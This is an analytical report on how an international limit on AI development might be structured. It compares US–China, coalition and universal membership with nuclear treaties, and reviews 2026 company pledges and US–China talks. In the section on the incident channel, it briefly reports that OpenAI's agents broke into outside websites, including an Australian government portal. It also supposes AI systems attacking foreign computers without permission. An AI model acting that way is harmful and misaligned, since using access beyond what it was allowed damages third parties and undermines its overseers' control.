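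Even a ban that only slowed progress would make a difference. In the example above, if the compute needed fell by a third each year rather than by two thirds, a violator would still need about 4,200 H100-equivalents after five years, instead of 130. But inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to find researchers working in secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years even though it needed laboratories and factories, and a few researchers with a new idea for training AI might need only some rented chips.

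## Who would have to join AI limits first?

Inspectors can check only those who agree to inspection, so an AI limit needs enough members at the start to be worth keeping. The United States and China could agree first and hope that others follow. A coalition could limit its own members and restrict everyone else. Or governments could wait until every country with a serious AI developer had joined.

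| Who agrees first | What outsiders may do | What happens when an outsider catches up |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Whatever they like | The two persuade it to join, loosen their limit or abandon it |
| A coalition | Only what the coalition permits or cannot prevent | Export controls and sanctions, then possibly sabotage |
| Everyone | Whatever they like until the limit takes effect | It becomes one more country whose consent the limit needs |

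### The United States and China

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued for starting with the United States and China. They called these the only AI superpowers because no other country had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. They wanted the two presidents to discuss the dangers face to face. Wider negotiations would follow, leading eventually to an international agency like the IAEA.

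The nuclear record supports the first half of this plan better than the second. Washington and Moscow agreed on limits without the other nuclear states, but none of those states later accepted numerical limits. Many countries joined the 1963 test ban after them, but most had no nuclear programme and gave up nothing by signing. France and China, whose tests the ban would have stopped, refused to join.

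Washington and Moscow also had plenty of time, since they signed their first limits in 1972 and China did not begin its rapid build-up until decades later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, they think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. It may take longer than that, because developers elsewhere learn partly from American and Chinese models and would have no new ones to learn from. But even five years would be little time to get a reluctant government to join.

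A lower limit would be easier for outsiders to undermine. China's missiles undermined the INF Treaty's limit of zero much sooner than they undermined the high caps on American and Russian warheads. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ operations per training run. This would be more like the INF Treaty's limit, because anyone with a few dozen advanced chips could exceed what the two strongest powers had accepted. Far fewer outsiders could exceed a cap of 10²⁷, but it would also let members train much more capable models, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

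### A coalition that restricts outsiders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also want the United States and China to go first, but they would not leave other countries free to continue. The two would form an executive council to govern the agreement. The council could later admit other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI development. Keeping it small would make the rules easier to change.

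Other countries could join as ordinary members in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country worked towards superintelligence, members could add sanctions and visa bans, and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues believe that if the two leading powers were worried enough, they could bring in nearly every other state and suppress dangerous work in the rest.

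Finke assumes a different membership, in which all the NATO states and China sign but some countries with much weaker AI capabilities do not. He does not recommend limiting membership to these signatories. He treats this as a pessimistic case because he expects members to press every country that could host a frontier developer to join. NATO's 32 members include the Netherlands, which has a chip-equipment industry, but not Taiwan, where companies package the chips, or South Korea, home to two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. A coalition trying to control chips would need Taiwan and South Korea more than it would need most NATO members.

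The nuclear powers used the Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls to try to stop other countries from building bombs. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for sales. These controls made it slower and more expensive to build a bomb, but Pakistan and North Korea still built theirs. An AI coalition would have one advantage, since its leaders, unlike the five recognised nuclear powers, would accept the same limit as everyone else.

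The coalition would also have to agree on whom to punish. Washington and Moscow never acted together against China, because whenever one proposed it, the other had its own reasons to decline. If a developer in France caught up, Washington would hesitate to cripple it, and Beijing would probably hesitate to cripple one in Russia.

Scher and colleagues recognise that members could also break the agreement themselves. Their draft would let existing chips stay in use for permitted purposes, so a violator could start a prohibited training run quickly. If the members dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier option so that people could keep using the AI they already have.

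The United States currently directs its chip controls at China, which would have to be its main partner in limiting AI. New rules of 16 November require data centres outside China to obtain an American licence before they rent US chips to Chinese companies, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). They also require special permission for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except by American companies. HK01 cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that American chips will still provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that rented abroad. Because of this dependence, Washington could offer China more chips in return for accepting a limit and inspections. But the longer the controls last, the more reason China has to make its own chips, and the less such an offer would be worth.

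### Waiting for everyone

If a limit took effect only after every relevant country had joined, nobody would have to worry about an outsider taking advantage of it. The Chinese government favours broad participation but does not insist on it. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether talks between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He said the United Nations should be the main channel, but that China was also willing to continue the talks, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi Jinping has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported.

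Requiring every state to join an agreement gives each one a veto. The 1996 nuclear test ban has this problem because it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so is about 10 per cent for 44 states, 77 per cent for five and 90 per cent for two. An AI agreement could therefore take effect once a few named countries had ratified it, and stay open to the rest.

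Two countries that wait for a third to join can also lose a limit they already have. The American demand to include China contributed to New START's expiry, though the war in Ukraine and the lack of inspections also counted against extending it. The treaty had survived the same demand in 2021, when President Biden and Russia extended it without China.

Delay would probably do more harm in AI than in nuclear arms control. If negotiators spent two years persuading the last few countries to join, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter would grow about sixfold at its present rate, and inspectors would have many more chips to find. But the US and China have no AI limit at present that delay could put at risk, and dropping a demand for other countries to join would not by itself produce one while Trump refuses to slow down.

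### Joining before catching up

Countries often accept a limit more readily before they have built what it restricts. Sweden and South Korea explored nuclear weapons and abandoned the effort before building any. But the Soviet Union refused a missile freeze while it was far behind and negotiated once it had nearly caught up.

Those cases support different conclusions because the limits were different. The freeze would have fixed the Soviet Union in a lower rank. Japan accepted a lower rank for its battleships but demanded equality after 12 years. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have classed it permanently as a country without nuclear weapons. A government may accept less than its rivals while it is weak, but it has little reason to commit to that permanently.

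An AI limit could avoid some of this resentment, depending on what it restricted. If China and the United States accepted the same cap on training, and Chinese developers could already reach it, China would not give up any rank. The United States would make the larger sacrifice, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among the costs of their plan. A freeze on existing models would instead preserve the American lead, giving China more reason to object.

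Countries further behind would lose only the right to build something they cannot build yet, but they might still ask what they would get in return. Scher and colleagues offer access to AI infrastructure, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises civilian nuclear technology. These countries might object more to the executive council, because India or France could sign an agreement on equal terms and then find that Washington and Beijing alone decided when to tighten or relax it. Admitting them to the council early would answer that objection, but each new member would make the rules harder to change.

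### Clauses for an outsider's growth

A treaty can set out in advance what happens if countries outside it build up their arsenals, and Albertson proposes such clauses for nuclear treaties. The withdrawal clauses in the ABM and INF treaties were vaguer. They allowed a party to leave over "extraordinary events" but did not say which events counted, so the party that wanted to leave could decide for itself.

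In suggesting four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, Finke imagines an outsider that was far behind but now has enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit, and is starting to build the data centre. Members that gave notice as soon as construction began would be free of the limit by the time even a very fast builder could start training. But if they took two months to detect the construction, the outsider could start training two months before they were free to respond.

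Four months would be short notice by historical standards. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so most gave longer notice. The notice period would also apply to every member. If China announced it was leaving, the United States would have only four months to persuade it to stay or prepare for a renewed race.

A treaty without an exit clause would not necessarily keep its members. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change in circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would probably count as such a change. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and anyone negotiating an AI limit today would foresee this one. A government worried about outsiders would therefore do better to have its right to withdraw written into the treaty.

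A clause could raise the limit instead of letting members leave. Suppose it allowed the United States and Russia to add one warhead each for every warhead China added. If China added 200, they could each add 200. Suppose they used each new allowance in full, and China responded each time by adding half as many warheads as the United States had just added. China would add another 100, then 50, and so on, until each of the three countries had about 400 more than at the start. If China matched the American additions in full, the increases would never end. The treaty would still restrain the United States and Russia, but China would strongly influence their limit.

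A clause in an AI agreement might let members train models as large as the largest one trained by an outsider. Members would not fall behind, but a single outsider could undo the limit for everyone, and some members might welcome that. A company that wanted a higher cap could rent chips to a developer in a non-member country and wait for that developer to exceed the existing cap. Finke raises a similar concern about any condition for relaxing limits, since companies with money at stake would work to satisfy it whatever its purpose.

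Members would also need a way to decide when an outsider had caught up. If any member could decide alone, the most impatient one could act too early, but if all had to agree, one could prevent the others from responding to a real threat. Requiring the United States and China to agree would at least stop either from using an exaggerated claim about a weaker country as an excuse, much as President Johnson used China in 1967 to help justify a missile defence.

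Finke recommends that the limit last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing more powerful AI safely. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, so a country that left because of an outsider would not have to claim that the technology had become safe.

### What companies have promised

None of the steps that companies and governments had taken by the end of November 2026 limited how large or capable an AI model could be.

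| Step in 2026 | Who took it | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions for a pause, February | Anthropic | Voluntary, depends on rivals |
| Outside evaluators inside the company, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September | Six American companies | Voluntary |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | United States and China | Talks and notification |
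| Human control of military AI, November | Trump and Xi | Unwritten understanding |

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. A new version of its safety policy, in effect from 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

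The new condition matters most when the race is close. Suppose a company is six months ahead and considers three months a significant lead. If its rivals continue at the same pace, it can pause for three months before the condition releases it. If it is only two months ahead, neither it nor any company behind it has to pause. Anthropic can reply that a pause by a company without a lead would do little to reduce the danger, since its competitors would carry on. But if every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause when they were level, which is when a joint pause would be most useful.

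In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

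Evaluators might discover a danger, but they do not slow development unless somebody acts on their findings. Companies would slow it by coordinating their pace, which none of them can do alone. American companies that agreed with one another to delay their products might face antitrust complaints unless the government approved.

Amodei wants to restrict China at the same time. HK01 reported that by early December he was urging Congress to ban exports of the most advanced chips to China, give itself the power to block export licences and require exported chips to report their location. He also wants American allies to adopt the same controls on chip-making equipment. A larger lead over China would make it easier for American companies to slow down without being overtaken. But if Congress wrote the controls into law, a president would find it harder to relax them in exchange for a Chinese limit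 on AI.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could become a starting point for domestic rules because all five leading American developers signed it, but no Chinese company did.

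The voluntary pledges that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev made in 1991 led to some of the deepest nuclear cuts. Both presidents commanded the forces that held the weapons, and they announced specific withdrawals. The AI companies that made pledges at the White House, by contrast, promised to supervise their work more closely without saying what they would give up.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

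American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

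Such a channel could help if an AI system attacked computers in the other country without its developer's permission. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that without one, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the two governments have not publicly defined an incident or said who would answer the call.

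Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said Chinese and US officials could next agree on grades of risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen if a government didn't report one. It also called for more countries to have a voice. A Chinese participant said that there had been too little time in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November.

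Bessent's aims for the dialogue overlapped with these. He said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could later help inspectors, since governments that measure a dangerous capability the same way can more easily agree on a limit.

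The incident channel resembles the American–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which preceded the first limits by eight months. But negotiations on those limits were already well advanced, so the agreement is weak evidence that an incident channel leads to further agreements.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they also held a three-way summit with Putin. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) quotes him as calling this "very important". But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) notes that no written statement from the meeting included it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government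 has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Bessent also described it in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of not launching a "major military operation" without a human involved. A commander who ordered an attack and left AI to select every target would satisfy the second version but probably not the first. The Chinese account was more general. Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that one.

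Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Kyle Chan of Brookings had said before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan thought Trump was more willing to allow talks because he was confident in the American lead. That confidence also gives Trump less reason to accept a limit.

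The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published three days earlier, suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the round took place or what came of it.

The dialogue takes place within the two countries' trade consultations, so a trade dispute could interrupt it, as arms sales to Taiwan interrupted the nuclear talks in 2024. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and HK01 reports that Washington has proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and threatened to raise it to 40 per cent if negotiations fail. But trade officials can bargain with tariffs and chip exports, which the nuclear negotiators could not. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
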